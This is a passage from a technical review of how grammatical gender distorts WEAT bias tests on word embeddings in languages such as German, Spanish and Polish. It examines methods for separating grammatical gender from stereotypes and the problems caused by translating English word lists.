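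One WEAT used the career and family words from the IAT, with male and female words as attributes. Another replaced the career and family words with masculine and feminine nouns for everyday objects, chosen because their genders are opposite in German and Spanish, like the words for the sun and the moon. If an embedding reflected only meaning, the second test should find very little. These are the results for the text as written:

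| Language | Career and family: test statistic | d | p | Masculine and feminine nouns: test statistic | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 1.6 | < 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Dutch | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| German | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 2.62 | 1.9 | < 0.01 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | see below | > 0.3 | 2.38 | 1.9 | < 0.001 |

The Spanish effect size for career and family is printed as "01.0", which must be a misprint. Its p-value is above 0.3, which fits an effect of 0.1 much better than 1.0, since an effect of 1.0 gave a p-value of 0.03 in Dutch.

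The stereotype was reliable only in English and Dutch. The grammatical effect was close to the maximum of 2 in both German and Spanish, so almost every masculine noun scored above almost every feminine one. McCurdy and Serbetçi also found that grammatical gender mattered more than topic for nouns about careers and families.

The German row resembles the balanced case in the illustration. Its test statistic for career and family is two and a half times the English one, but its effect size is only about half as large. Raw test statistics are not strictly comparable between embeddings, but a large difference between means with a modest d implies that the scores within each list were widely spread, as a mixture of genders would make them.

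A corpus of under 3 million words is tiny by current standards, so its word vectors are noisy. However, the size of the grammatical effect does not seem to depend on the corpus being so small. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan ran a similar test, which they call GG-WEAT, on embeddings of far larger corpora and got effect sizes between 1.55 (German) and 1.85 (Polish).

McCurdy and Serbetçi also split the career and family words by gender, using new lists of five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. In the illustration, a comparison within one gender would recover the stereotype, because every word has the same shift. For the real words, the difference between career and family was close to zero among masculine nouns, where the test statistics were −0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish. Among feminine nouns, the test statistic was 0.80 in German, with an effect size of 1.1 and a p-value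 of 0.04, and 0.19 in Spanish. The effect of topic therefore depended on gender, which a model that adds the two effects cannot capture. Using nouns of a single gender may not give a clean measure of the stereotype, although with only five words per list, one or two unusual nouns could affect the result.

Lemmatising nearly removed the grammatical effect. The test statistics for masculine and feminine nouns fell from 2.62 and 2.38 to less than 0.2. But the career and family association also became weaker, in both German and English. English has no noun genders to remove, so the drop there probably came from changing "she" to "he". Much of the information in a text about men, women and careers is in sentences with those pronouns, so a correction that merges them removes part of what the test is meant to measure. McCurdy and Serbetçi do not give effect sizes for the lemmatised text, so it is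 unclear whether the German d rose, as it would in the illustration without the grammatical shift.

### Does grammatical gender carry meaning?

McCurdy and Serbetçi call the grammatical effect an artefact because they think it reflects how articles and similar words are distributed in the text, and tells us nothing valid about what the nouns mean. But some cognitive scientists hold the neo-Whorfian view that the grammar of a person's native language subtly influences how they think. If German speakers really thought of keys as somewhat masculine, a WEAT score that associated *Schlüssel* (key, masculine) with the male words would be partly right.

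The best-known evidence comes from a 2003 book chapter by Lera Boroditsky and her colleagues. They chose 24 nouns with opposite genders in German and Spanish. Native speakers of each language gave the first three adjectives that came to mind for each noun, and English speakers rated the adjectives as masculine or feminine. The whole experiment took place in English. German speakers described a key as hard, heavy and jagged, while Spanish speakers, whose word for key (*llave*) is feminine, called it beautiful, elegant and fragile. The ratings correlated with the noun's gender in the German or Spanish speaker's own language.

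Anne Mickan and two colleagues reported in 2014 that they had tried twice to replicate this experiment and failed both times. They also noted that the original, though widely cited, had appeared only as a summary in the chapter.

Corpora offer another way to test the idea. If speakers describe feminine things in more feminine terms, the words around a noun should still indicate its gender after lemmatising has removed the agreement. In *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, Katharina Kann tested this on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including French, Hebrew, Polish, Russian and Spanish. She trained word2vec on several versions of each corpus and used a classifier to predict the gender of common inanimate nouns from their vectors. The classifier beat always guessing the more common gender by up to 30 percentage points when the surrounding words kept their endings,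 but it was not significantly better than this baseline in any language when those words were in their dictionary forms. Word2vec ignores spelling, so this is also direct evidence that the gender information in the vectors comes from agreement.

Kann concluded that grammatical gender does not influence how people describe inanimate objects. The evidence from a second experiment, which looked for a single direction in the vector space that tracks gender, was slightly less clear. In French, the correlation between that direction and the noun's gender fell from 0.85 to 0.07 after full lemmatising. But when Kann lemmatised only the surrounding words, the correlation was still 0.42 in Russian and 0.33 in Slovak. She reports that these are not significantly different from zero, but they are not obviously negligible.

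Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, did find a link between a noun's gender and the adjectives used with it. They extracted noun-adjective pairs from Wikipedia in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, lemmatised the adjectives and discarded rare ones, which are the most likely to be lemmatised wrongly. They calculated the mutual information between gender and adjective, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. For nouns that denote inanimate things, it ranged from 0.02 bits in Polish to 0.07 in Spanish and was statistically significant in all six languages. For nouns that denote people and animals, it was higher, between 0.06 and 0.13 bits. They also found a link between gender and verbs. As a check, they measured the mutual information between gender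 and whether a noun was singular or plural, and found less than 0.001 bits.

The two results can be reconciled because Kann's classifier had to predict the gender of individual nouns, while Williams and colleagues pooled up to 33 million noun–adjective pairs per language, enough to detect a very weak association. Williams and colleagues did not establish what causes the association. Their measure, mutual information, is symmetrical, so it cannot show that gender influences the choice of adjective, and they did not examine whether the adjectives were stereotypical.

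Grammatical gender could be linked to certain adjectives without influencing thought. In Polish, the names of sciences are nearly all feminine because they share an ending, and writers often call sciences "applied" or "theoretical". Those adjectives will then occur more often with feminine nouns, but only because they suit sciences.

Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tested whether meaning explains the link in this way. They built a statistical model in which a noun's meaning can affect both its gender and its adjectives, and gender can also affect the adjectives directly. It lets them estimate which adjectives writers would use if a noun had a different gender but the same meaning. They represented meaning with word2vec vectors from lemmatised text with adjectives removed and, separately, with vectors from WordNet,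 a database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of". In German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, the mutual information between gender and adjectives was between 0.24 and 0.55 bits before they controlled for meaning and below 0.001 in every language afterwards. The remainder still differed significantly from what they got with randomly assigned genders.

Their estimate depends on how well the vectors represent meaning, and they do so crudely. For example, similarities between the Polish WordNet vectors have a correlation of 0.09 with human judgements of similarity. The word2vec version may also underestimate the effect of gender. If gender did change how people think about an object, it might also change the verbs they use with it, and controlling for a vector learned from those verbs would remove some of the effect. The WordNet vectors avoid this problem because they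 do not come from running text, and they gave even smaller estimates. The evidence so far favours Kann's conclusion, at least for common nouns in Wikipedia.

Even if Boroditsky is right, the part of a WEAT score that survives lemmatising is much smaller than the part that comes from grammatical agreement. The Polish result is therefore not evidence that Poles think of science as female.

"Artefact" is a less suitable word if the aim is to predict what a program will do with the vectors, because the feminine lean of *fuerza* or *fizyka* is present in the numbers and can affect any system that compares them. McCurdy and Serbetçi give a possible example from the translation service Yandex. It translated "the table is hard" into German with *der Tisch*, the masculine word for the piece of furniture, but "the table is soft" with *die Tabelle*, a feminine word for a table of figures. They add that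 the cause of this error is far from certain.

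## Can grammatical gender be separated from gender stereotypes?

*Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages* (Onnis and Lim, 2024) compared inanimate nouns with words such as "male" and "female" in 26 gendered languages and found that the nouns tended to be closer to the word that matched their grammatical gender. To measure stereotypes separately, researchers have tried removing gender markings from the training text, comparing words in pairs so that grammar cancels out, and subtracting grammatical gender from trained vectors. All three methods reduce the effect of grammatical gender, but it is harder to show that the remaining association is a stereotype, because words for men and women differ in both grammatical gender and the gender of the people they describe.

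### Removing gender from the training text

McCurdy and Serbetçi lemmatised every word in their corpora, which merges Spanish *doctor* and *doctora* into one vector. Gonen and colleagues wanted to keep such words separate. In word2vec training, each word is both a target, whose vector is being learned, and a context word for its neighbours. They used a version of word2vec in which a word can take different forms in these two roles, and changed only the context words. Italian *viaggio* (journey) and *gita* (trip) keep their own vectors, but the word for "long" beside them, normally *lungo* or *lunga*, has the same form in both cases.

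They tried two ways of doing this. One replaces each context word with its dictionary form. The other keeps the word's number and tense and changes only its gender, for example by making every article and adjective feminine. Context nouns stay as they are, because nouns do not agree with other nouns.

They measured the effect of grammatical gender on 529 pairs of inanimate nouns from SimLex-999, a set of word pairs with human ratings of similarity. In Italian, pairs with the same gender had an average cosine similarity of 0.442 and pairs with different genders 0.385, a gap of 0.057. The English translations of the same pairs had a gap of only 0.009, so grammar seems to account for the other 0.048. In German the gap was 0.076, against 0.043 for the English translations. The larger English gap suggests that German nouns that share a gender are also somewhat closer in meaning, at least in this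 sample, which matters for any method that learns gender from examples.

Gonen and colleagues first tried a method designed for English that does not require retraining the embeddings. It finds a direction in the vector space that runs between female and male words, and sets the component of every inanimate noun along that direction to zero. Nouns of the same gender were still closer to each other afterwards, and the method closed only 17 per cent of the Italian gap. It would not help with WEAT in any case, because it removes a stereotype about science along with the grammatical gender of the word for science.

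Changing the text worked much better, but only with a carefully adjusted morphological analyser, a tool that lists the dictionary form and grammatical features of each word form. The Italian analyser puts *delle* ("of the", feminine plural) under *della* and its masculine counterpart *dei* under *del*, so lemmatising leaves them distinct. Gonen and colleagues matched such pairs by hand. *Delle* also corresponds to two masculine forms, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*. If a program always chooses *degli*, it appears beside nearly all the feminine nouns while most masculine nouns keep *dei*, so the articles still distinguish the genders. Gonen and colleagues therefore chose the form whose frequency was closest to that of the original word. German *eine* has a rare masculine reading, so a program that converts everything to masculine leaves it unchanged, and it continues to mark feminine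 nouns.

The table gives the share of the extra gap, relative to English, that each method closed.

| Method | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the male–female direction in finished vectors | 17% | – |
| Changing context words to masculine, without the fixes | 35% | 12% |
| Lemmatising context words, without the manual matching | 12.5% | – |
| Lemmatising context words, best version | 69% | 100% |
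| Changing context words to one gender, best version | 92% (feminine) | 48% (neuter) |

The better method for one language was the worse one for the other, so anyone applying this approach to a new language has to experiment. The new vectors also agreed slightly more with human similarity ratings in both languages, and they raised the accuracy of word translation between Italian and English by about 1.3 percentage points in each direction.

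Gonen and colleagues did not run WEAT on these vectors, and their method may weaken the stereotypes that WEAT measures. Their hand-made Italian list pairs *lui* (he) with *lei* (she), so changing the context to feminine also turns "he" into "she". If a text often mentions "he" near the word for "salary", that association would be lost. Associations with nouns, such as *madre* (mother) near the word for "home", would survive. McCurdy and Serbetçi's lemmatised English corpus, in which "she" became "he", lost part of its career association in this way.

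### Comparing "doctor" with "doctora"

Zhou and colleagues left the text alone and changed the test. They worked with occupations that have two forms, such as *enfermero* and *enfermera* (nurse). The first leans towards male words and the second towards female words, and neither lean is a stereotype. They looked instead for an imbalance. If the embedding treats the sexes alike, the masculine form should lean towards the male words exactly as far as the feminine form leans towards the female ones. For one pair of words, with w_m the masculine form and w_f the feminine, their measure of bias is

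b = | |s(w_m, A, B)| − |s(w_f, A, B)| |

If *doctor* scores 0.12 and *doctora* scores −0.16, then b = 0.04.

A little algebra shows why this should remove grammatical gender. Let t be how far the job itself leans towards men, and let c be everything that separates the two forms, whether it comes from their meaning or from the articles and adjectives around them. Then

s(w_m) = t + c

s(w_f) = t − c

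When c is larger than the absolute value of t, the absolute values of the two scores are c + t and c − t, which differ by 2t. Agreement is part of c, so it cancels out of this difference. In the example, c is 0.14 and t is −0.02, and the negative t means that the job leans slightly female.

For a whole list, Zhou and colleagues add up the scores of the masculine forms and of the feminine forms before comparing them. They call the result the modified WEAT, or MWEAT:

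MWEAT = | |sum of s over masculine forms| − |sum of s over feminine forms| |

By the same algebra, this is twice the absolute value of the sum of all the t values, so a job that leans male cancels one that leans female by the same amount. MWEAT therefore measures an imbalance that the masculine or feminine forms share across the list, and is a poor measure of whether engineers seem male and nurses female.

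The imbalance was large in fastText vectors from Wikipedia. MWEAT was 3.69 for 58 Spanish occupations and 2.34 for 23 French ones, with p-values that round to zero. Because the score is a sum, it grows with the length of the list. The imbalance per occupation is about 0.06 in Spanish and 0.10 in French, so it is greater in French despite the lower score.

In Spanish, the feminine forms lay further towards the female side than the masculine forms did towards the male side. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as unequal treatment of the two genders. Another cause may be that Spanish uses masculine plurals for mixed groups, so that *los doctores* can include women. The masculine forms would then occur in less distinctly male contexts, whatever people think about the job. As a result, c would no longer be the same for both forms, and grammar would affect the score again. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan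 raise the related objection that the masculine and feminine signals may differ in strength where a language has more nouns of one gender, in which case using both forms does not cancel them.

The scores of individual jobs are more informative. Zhou and colleagues dropped the outer absolute value, so that the sign showed whether a job leaned male or female, and compared the Spanish scores with ordinary association scores for the same jobs in English. The rank correlation was 0.45 (p = 0.0004). "Nurse" and "mathematician" leaned the same way in both languages, while "chef" did not. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it is some evidence that the pair method recovers a stereotype, since Spanish grammar is very unlikely to have produced agreement with English.

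The method works only for nouns that have both a masculine and a feminine form. Zhou and colleagues left out words such as French *médecin* (doctor), which has one form, and this is partly why the French list is short. Names of sciences also have one form, so MWEAT cannot fix the test that went wrong in Polish. Listing both forms of a word in an ordinary WEAT, as Lauscher and Glavaš do in their translated lists, has the same limit.

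### Finding a direction for grammatical gender

To separate grammatical from semantic gender in the vectors of inanimate nouns, Zhou and colleagues estimated a direction for each. For the semantic direction, they took the differences between the vectors of paired words such as *hombre* (man) and *mujer* (woman) and found the direction along which those differences vary most. For the grammatical direction, they applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns. The grammatical direction predicted the gender of nouns it had not been fitted to with 92 per cent accuracy in Spanish and 83 per cent in French.

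The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, which corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees. They overlap, as one would expect, because *mujer* is feminine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues then removed the grammatical part from the semantic direction:

**d**_s = **d** − (**d** · **g**) **g**

Here **d** is the original semantic direction and **g** the grammatical one, both of length 1. The cosine between them is 0.389, so the subtraction removes about 15 per cent of the squared length of **d**. Most of the plotted inanimate Spanish nouns, such as the words for "map" and "spoon", were close to zero along the corrected direction, while male and female occupation words remained on opposite sides.

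Zhou and colleagues used this direction to reduce bias. They moved the two forms of each occupation along **d**_s until both were equally far from zero, and removed the **d**_s component from inanimate nouns. The MWEAT score fell from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French, and neither remaining score was significant. A version that first removed gender bias from English vectors and aligned the Spanish or French vectors with them gave the same scores, with higher p-values.

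These figures do not show that WEAT can measure stereotypes separately from grammatical gender, because the procedure removes the stereotype and keeps grammatical gender. The fall in MWEAT is also almost automatic, since the procedure makes the two forms symmetrical along an axis built from words much like the test's own male and female words. Zhou and colleagues warn that some bias may remain. Researchers had found that English words with similar stereotypes still clustered together after a correction of this kind, but the same check does not work in gendered languages, where masculine and feminine words cluster for grammatical reasons.

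A translation task gives more independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues used vectors that place English and Spanish in one space to solve analogies such as "good is to doctor as *buena* is to what?", where the feminine adjective calls for *doctora*. They scored each answer by one divided by its rank among the candidates, so a perfect score is 1. The average was 0.69 for masculine occupations and 0.21 for feminine ones. After the full correction, the averages were 0.64 and 0.35, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29.

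Removing gender bias without a separate grammatical direction can make measured bias worse, as Kirtane and Anand (2022) found for Marathi in *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*. They ranked masculine job titles by closeness to male words and feminine titles by closeness to female words, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean no bias. Zeroing a single gender direction helped in Hindi, but in Marathi, which also has a neuter gender, the correlation fell from 0.43 to between 0.22 and 0.24. They suspect that full removal damages words such as "king", which are male by definition. Partial removal, which adds the same average vector back to every word, raised the Marathi correlation to between 0.64 and 0.76. Some of that gain may be an artifact, because adding the same vector to every word makes all the words more alike.

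### Repeated subtraction

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan wanted to remove grammatical gender and keep the stereotype, which is what WEAT needs. They used ready-made fastText vectors, so their method requires neither the training text nor an analyser. It begins with inanimate masculine and feminine nouns from corpora in which linguists have annotated each noun's gender. They filtered out nouns for people and animals, since those have semantic gender too, and trained a linear support vector classifier on 6,000 of the remaining nouns. This kind of classifier finds the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin. The direction at right angles to the boundary, **g**, is the estimate of grammatical gender. They then subtract each word's component along it:

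**w′** = **w** − (**w** · **g**) **g**

The subtraction does not change a word vector at right angles to **g**. Zhou and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the semantic direction. For WEAT, it matters little whether the target words or the attribute words are changed, because the inner product of **w′** with any attribute word **a** equals the inner product of **w** with **a** after the same subtraction is applied to **a**. The cosines can differ only because the vectors' lengths can differ.

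The number of passes matters. Accuracy began above 96 per cent, and after one pass a new classifier trained on the corrected vectors was still right about 75 per cent of the time on average, so a single direction does not hold all the information about gender. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan therefore keep training new classifiers and removing their directions until accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Their charts show 15 passes, which is few compared with the vectors' 300 dimensions. The result also counts against Zhou and colleagues' use of a single grammatical direction, which presumably left some grammatical information in **d**_s.

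Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had used the same loop to remove gender bias from English vectors in *Null It Out* (2020). After 35 passes, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent, which is about chance. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still managed 85 per cent. This may not matter much for WEAT. Its association scores are computed from inner products between word vectors, so apart from the division by length, they can reflect only what a linear classifier could also find. But a translation program or another neural network that uses the corrected vectors could still recover the gender.

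Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used GG-WEAT to check how much grammatical gender remained after the correction. The test compares how close masculine and feminine inanimate nouns are to male and female words. It pairs nouns that have similar meanings but opposite genders, such as the Italian words for "molecule" (feminine) and "atom" (masculine), so that stereotypes should not favour either list. They rejected pairs such as Spanish *moda* (fashion) and *baloncesto* (basketball) because these words carry gender stereotypes. If the correction works, the GG-WEAT score should fall towards zero, but one pass left it above 1.0 in every language.

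### The scores before and after

The table gives the effect sizes before and after the full correction. The p-values in brackets are those after the correction. The science test is a version of T8 with the humanities in place of the arts, and the career test is a version of T6.

| Language | Science | Career | GG-WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 → 0.43 (0.10) | 0.77 → 1.14 (0.01) | 1.82 → 0.40 (0.20) |
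| German | 0.50 → 0.69 (0.02) | 0.85 → 0.91 (0.03) | 1.55 → 0.30 (0.26) |
| Italian | −0.01 → 0.35 (0.15) | 0.75 → 0.91 (0.03) | 1.79 → 0.58 (0.11) |
| Polish | −0.26 → −0.07 (0.58) | 0.59 → 0.91 (0.03) | 1.85 → 1.34 (0.001) |
| Spanish | −0.32 → 0.04 (0.46) | 1.31 → 1.52 (0.001) | 1.83 → 1.23 (0.001) |

The correction moved all ten gender scores in the stereotype-congruent direction, by 0.24 on average. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan judge success by whether a score has the same sign as the IAT result for the same country or language, and they count eight of the ten corrected scores as matches. This standard is lenient, and seven of the ten signs already matched before the correction, so the result is weaker evidence for the correction than it might seem. Only the Italian science score clearly changed sign, and at 0.35 it is not significant. The Spanish science score is now positive too, but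 at 0.04 they reasonably treat it as neutral.

The science test reaches significance only in German, where the two word lists already had equal numbers of feminine nouns. A smaller spread within the lists would raise the German score even if the difference between them stayed the same, as in the illustrative model with balanced lists.

The career test is better evidence for the method. Its scores had the right sign before the correction, and all five are significant after it. The uncorrected scores for Polish (0.59) and Italian (0.75) were probably not significant, because the word lists are so short. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan state that every set has at least eight words, but their published career and family lists have six or seven, and the German lists of names have five. With so few words, replacing one or two could change a result.

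GG-WEAT fell steeply in French, German and Italian. The remaining effects are not significant, but the reported p-values are consistent with lists of only about ten nouns each, and an effect has to reach roughly 0.75 to be significant with lists that short. The remaining Italian effect, 0.58, is larger than the corrected Italian science score. In Polish and Spanish the grammatical effect is still large. The Polish d of 1.34 means that grammatical gender accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance in the nouns' scores, down from 86 per cent. In Spanish it accounts for about 38 per cent. The science test also found nothing in these two languages, so a corrected score near zero there cannot show whether the text contains the stereotype.

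Removing grammatical gender moved more than 90 per cent of the 2,000 inanimate nouns tested in each language closer to neutral. The score for Spanish *fuerza* (strength) fell from 1.0 to −0.01. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan had wondered whether the word's feminine grammatical gender masked a male stereotype, but none appeared. The vectors also kept their general quality, as accuracy on analogies about family words and capital cities stayed the same or rose, by up to 3 percentage points in Polish. Scores on the tests of harmless associations changed by at most 0.07 in the other four languages, but in Polish the score for flowers and insects rose from 1.00 to 1.34 and the score for instruments and weapons from 0.71 to 1.19. Grammatical gender had apparently been weakening Polish tests unrelated to men and women.

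Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan also measured the remaining grammatical gender using Gonen and colleagues' comparison with English noun pairs. The correction closed 61 per cent of the gap in Italian, 53 in French, 40 in Spanish, 36 in Polish and 21 in German. German is the language most resistant to correction by this measure but the least resistant by GG-WEAT. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trust GG-WEAT more because it does not assume that English and the other language arrange meanings in the same way.

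### Why some of the gender remains

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that a classifier with two classes is too simple for Polish. Polish has a neuter, and its plural has a separate pair of classes, one for groups that include men and one for everything else. The method ignores neuter nouns in both Polish and German. This cannot be the whole explanation, because German has a neuter and gave the best results on GG-WEAT, while Spanish has only two genders and did nearly as badly as Polish. FastText's use of spelling could also play a part, but Polish and Spanish were again the most resistant when the researchers repeated GG-WEAT with word2vec vectors, which ignore spelling.

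They also suggest that the neutral science scores may be partly correct. In 2021, according to Eurostat, women were 47 per cent of scientists and engineers in Spain and 46 per cent in Poland, compared with 39 per cent in France, 37 in Germany and 21 in Italy. By this reasoning Italy should have the highest science score, but its corrected score is lower than those of France and Germany. Poland also has the highest IAT score for science of the six countries, so if the neutral scores are correct, agreement with the IAT is the wrong standard of success. A third suggestion is that men have historically dominated the humanities as well as the sciences, which could explain why science scores are lower than career scores in every language, including English (0.88 against 1.66).

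Another possible cause is the classifier itself. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied methods that remove a concept by training a classifier to recognise it. They proved that a maximum-margin classifier can rely partly on other features correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A correlation among the few examples nearest the boundary is enough to cause this. The direction that the method subtracts is then tilted slightly toward the other features, so the subtraction affects both kinds of information.

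An invented example shows how a tilt in the classifier's direction could affect WEAT. Each noun's vector has two coordinates, grammatical gender (positive for masculine) and stereotype (positive for male). Two science nouns with the same stereotype but opposite genders have the vectors (0.20, 0.10) and (−0.20, 0.10). Removing each vector's component along the true grammatical direction, (1, 0), correctly leaves both at (0, 0.10). If the classifier instead finds the direction (0.96, 0.28), the same step leaves the masculine noun at about (−0.01, 0.04) and the feminine noun at about (−0.04, 0.15), so the feminine noun's male stereotype is almost four times as strong as the masculine noun's.

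A classifier would tilt in this direction if the masculine nouns in its training set tended to concern male topics. Since the science lists are almost entirely feminine and the humanities lists less so, this error would raise the science score and look like a successful correction. A tilt the other way would lower the score. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan argue that a large, random set of inanimate nouns keeps other properties out of **g**, but Kumar and colleagues' proof suggests that a large set alone does not prevent the problem. The gap in English between the translations of same-gender and different-gender German nouns also suggests that gender and meaning are somewhat related. However, Kumar and colleagues studied classifiers for whole texts, and their worst case, in which repeated subtraction destroys all useful information, did not happen here. The quality checks rule out widespread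 damage, but they could miss a small tilt along the one axis that WEAT measures.

Later methods avoid the loop of classifiers. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes all linear information about a label in one step while changing the vectors as little as possible. One version applies when the label of every item is known, as it is for nouns in a dictionary:

**x′** = **x** − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (**z** − mean of **z**)

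Here **z** encodes the noun's gender, Σ_xz is the covariance between the vectors and the genders, and Σ_zz⁺ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance of the genders. With genders as labels, this amounts to subtracting the average vector of a noun's gender from the noun's vector and adding back the average of all nouns. The same correction would undo the shift in the illustrative model. It doesn't require deciding when to stop, and it treats neuter as a third label.

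Work on language models gives some support to such averaging. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) compared three ways of finding the grammatical direction in Spanish and French contextual embeddings. The difference between the masculine and feminine averages removed 93 per cent of the gender gap among inanimate nouns, compared with 77 per cent for a support vector classifier and 44 per cent for linear discriminant analysis.

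Averaging does not solve the problem of correlated meanings. If a language's masculine nouns include more male topics, the average masculine vector contains that difference, and subtracting it removes part of the stereotype. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that removes linear information about one label while preserving the relation between the vectors and a second label. To use it with WEAT, a researcher would need an independent measure of the stereotype as the second label, such as ratings from speakers of the language.

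## What happens when the English word lists are translated?

The methods for removing grammatical gender start from existing word lists in the language. Researchers mostly made those lists by translating the English ones from 2017, and translation can spoil a test even in a language without grammatical gender, such as Turkish. WEAT compares the vectors of particular words, so a translated word has to occur in the same kinds of sentences as the English one, which even a correct dictionary equivalent may not do.

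### Where translation goes wrong

Many words have several senses, which other languages may divide among different words. English "man", for example, can mean a male person or humankind (Raymakers, 2020, *Gender bias in word embeddings of different languages*). English "dance" is both a noun and a verb, and one German version of the arts list has the verb *tanzen* while another has the noun *Tanz* (Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki, 2024, *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings*). Swedish has no general word for "uncle", so a translator must choose between *farbror* (a father's brother) and *morbror* (a mother's brother).

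Pronouns are a particular problem because the gender tests rely on them. Dutch *zij* and German *sie* both mean "she" and "they", so their vectors mix sentences about one woman with sentences about groups of people. Italian *suo* means both "his" and "her", but this is less harmful. If both attribute lists include *suo* and have the same length, it adds the same amount to both averages, so d is the same as if the word were not there. *Sie* is only in the female list, so its effect does not cancel out.

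Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so more words are ambiguous. *AraWEAT* (Lauscher, Takieddin et al., 2020) includes an Arabic version of the test that compares mathematics and arts. Its first arts word can be read as *shiʿr* (poetry) or *shaʿr* (hair), and its word for "male" can also be read as *dhikr*, a religious term for the remembrance of God. For "addition", the list uses *iḍāfa*, the general word for adding something, rather than *jamʿ*, the usual word for the arithmetical operation.

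Some single English words become phrases when translated. Lauscher and Glavaš's Spanish list of weapons has *arma de fuego* for "firearm". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) criticises this as too literal, because Spanish speakers do not commonly use the phrase for weapons. An embedding also usually has a vector for each word in the phrase but none for the phrase itself. A researcher can drop the item or average the vectors of its words, but the average for *arma de fuego* includes the vectors for "of" and "fire". "Calculus" is also a phrase of several words in Arabic, and the Arabic list has the single word for "analysis" instead.

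Other words, most often names, are missing from the vocabulary altogether, and the shorter lists make it harder for a test to reach significance.

Where a noun has a masculine and a feminine form, the translator must choose one or include both. Machine translation tends to choose the masculine. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) used fastText vectors to compare words before and after Google Translate translated them into Italian. Most of the English words were closer to "she" than to "he", but many leaned male after translation because Google Translate often picked masculine forms. Including both forms avoids this, although mixing genders in a list lowers d, as in the illustrative model of grammatical gender.

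First names hardly translate. Names like Jamel and Latoya are rare in Croatian and Turkish texts, and the contrast between European American and African American names concerns American society. A name that does occur may mean something else in the other language. The eight female names in the career test (T6) include Joan, a man's name in Catalan, and Donna, the Italian word for "woman".

### XWEAT: one set of lists in seven languages

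Lauscher and Glavaš called their multilingual lists XWEAT. From languages for which they could find native speakers, they chose German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish to cover several language families. A program translated the English lists, and then one native speaker of each language, also fluent in English, corrected errors and replaced words that did not fit well. When a translation had masculine and feminine forms, as with German *Freund* and *Freundin* (friend), the native speakers included both.

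They left the names unchanged and discarded a test if the vocabulary contained 20 per cent or less of the words in any of its lists. This removed the three race tests (T3 to T5) and the age test (T10) in every language except English. T6 remained because its names, such as Paul and Lisa, are common enough to appear in other languages. The rule is lenient, since a list of eight words passes with two, and the article does not give how many words each list kept.

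A separate fastText model was trained on each language's Wikipedia. The table gives the effect sizes, with "ns" for those reported as not significant.

| Language | T1 Flowers and insects | T2 Instruments and weapons | T6 Names, career and family | T7 Mathematics and arts | T8 Science and arts | T9 Physical and mental illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.56 |
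| German | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 0.46 ns | 0.05 ns | 0.82 ns | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| Italian | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.10 ns | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Croatian | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 0.72 ns | 0.13 ns | −0.40 ns | 0.81 |
| Russian | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.87 | 0.59 ns | 0.37 ns | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| Turkish | 1.21 | 0.83 | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 | 1.09 ns | 0.97 |

The article gives the Turkish average as 0.88, but the six Turkish scores average 0.97, the figure shown here. The other six averages are correct. The mistake is probably in one of the last three Turkish scores or in the average itself, because a separate average for T1, T2 and T6 matches those scores.

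The tests for flowers and weapons are significant in all seven languages, so the method transfers at least to associations that hardly anyone disputes. T6, which tests the association of men with careers, is also significant everywhere, and its scores have the narrowest range of any test, from 1.59 to 1.87. They may be this similar partly because T6 compares the same sixteen English names in every language. A German or Russian Wikipedia article that mentions a Steve or an Amy is probably about someone from an English-speaking country, so the test may partly measure how each Wikipedia describes Americans and Britons. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used local names for their career test, and before any correction for grammatical gender they got 0.85 in German, 0.75 in Italian and 1.31 in Spanish, against 1.59, 1.72 and 1.67 here. Their English score was closer, at 1.66 against 1.83. They also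 used shorter lists and different training text, so the names may not explain the whole gap.

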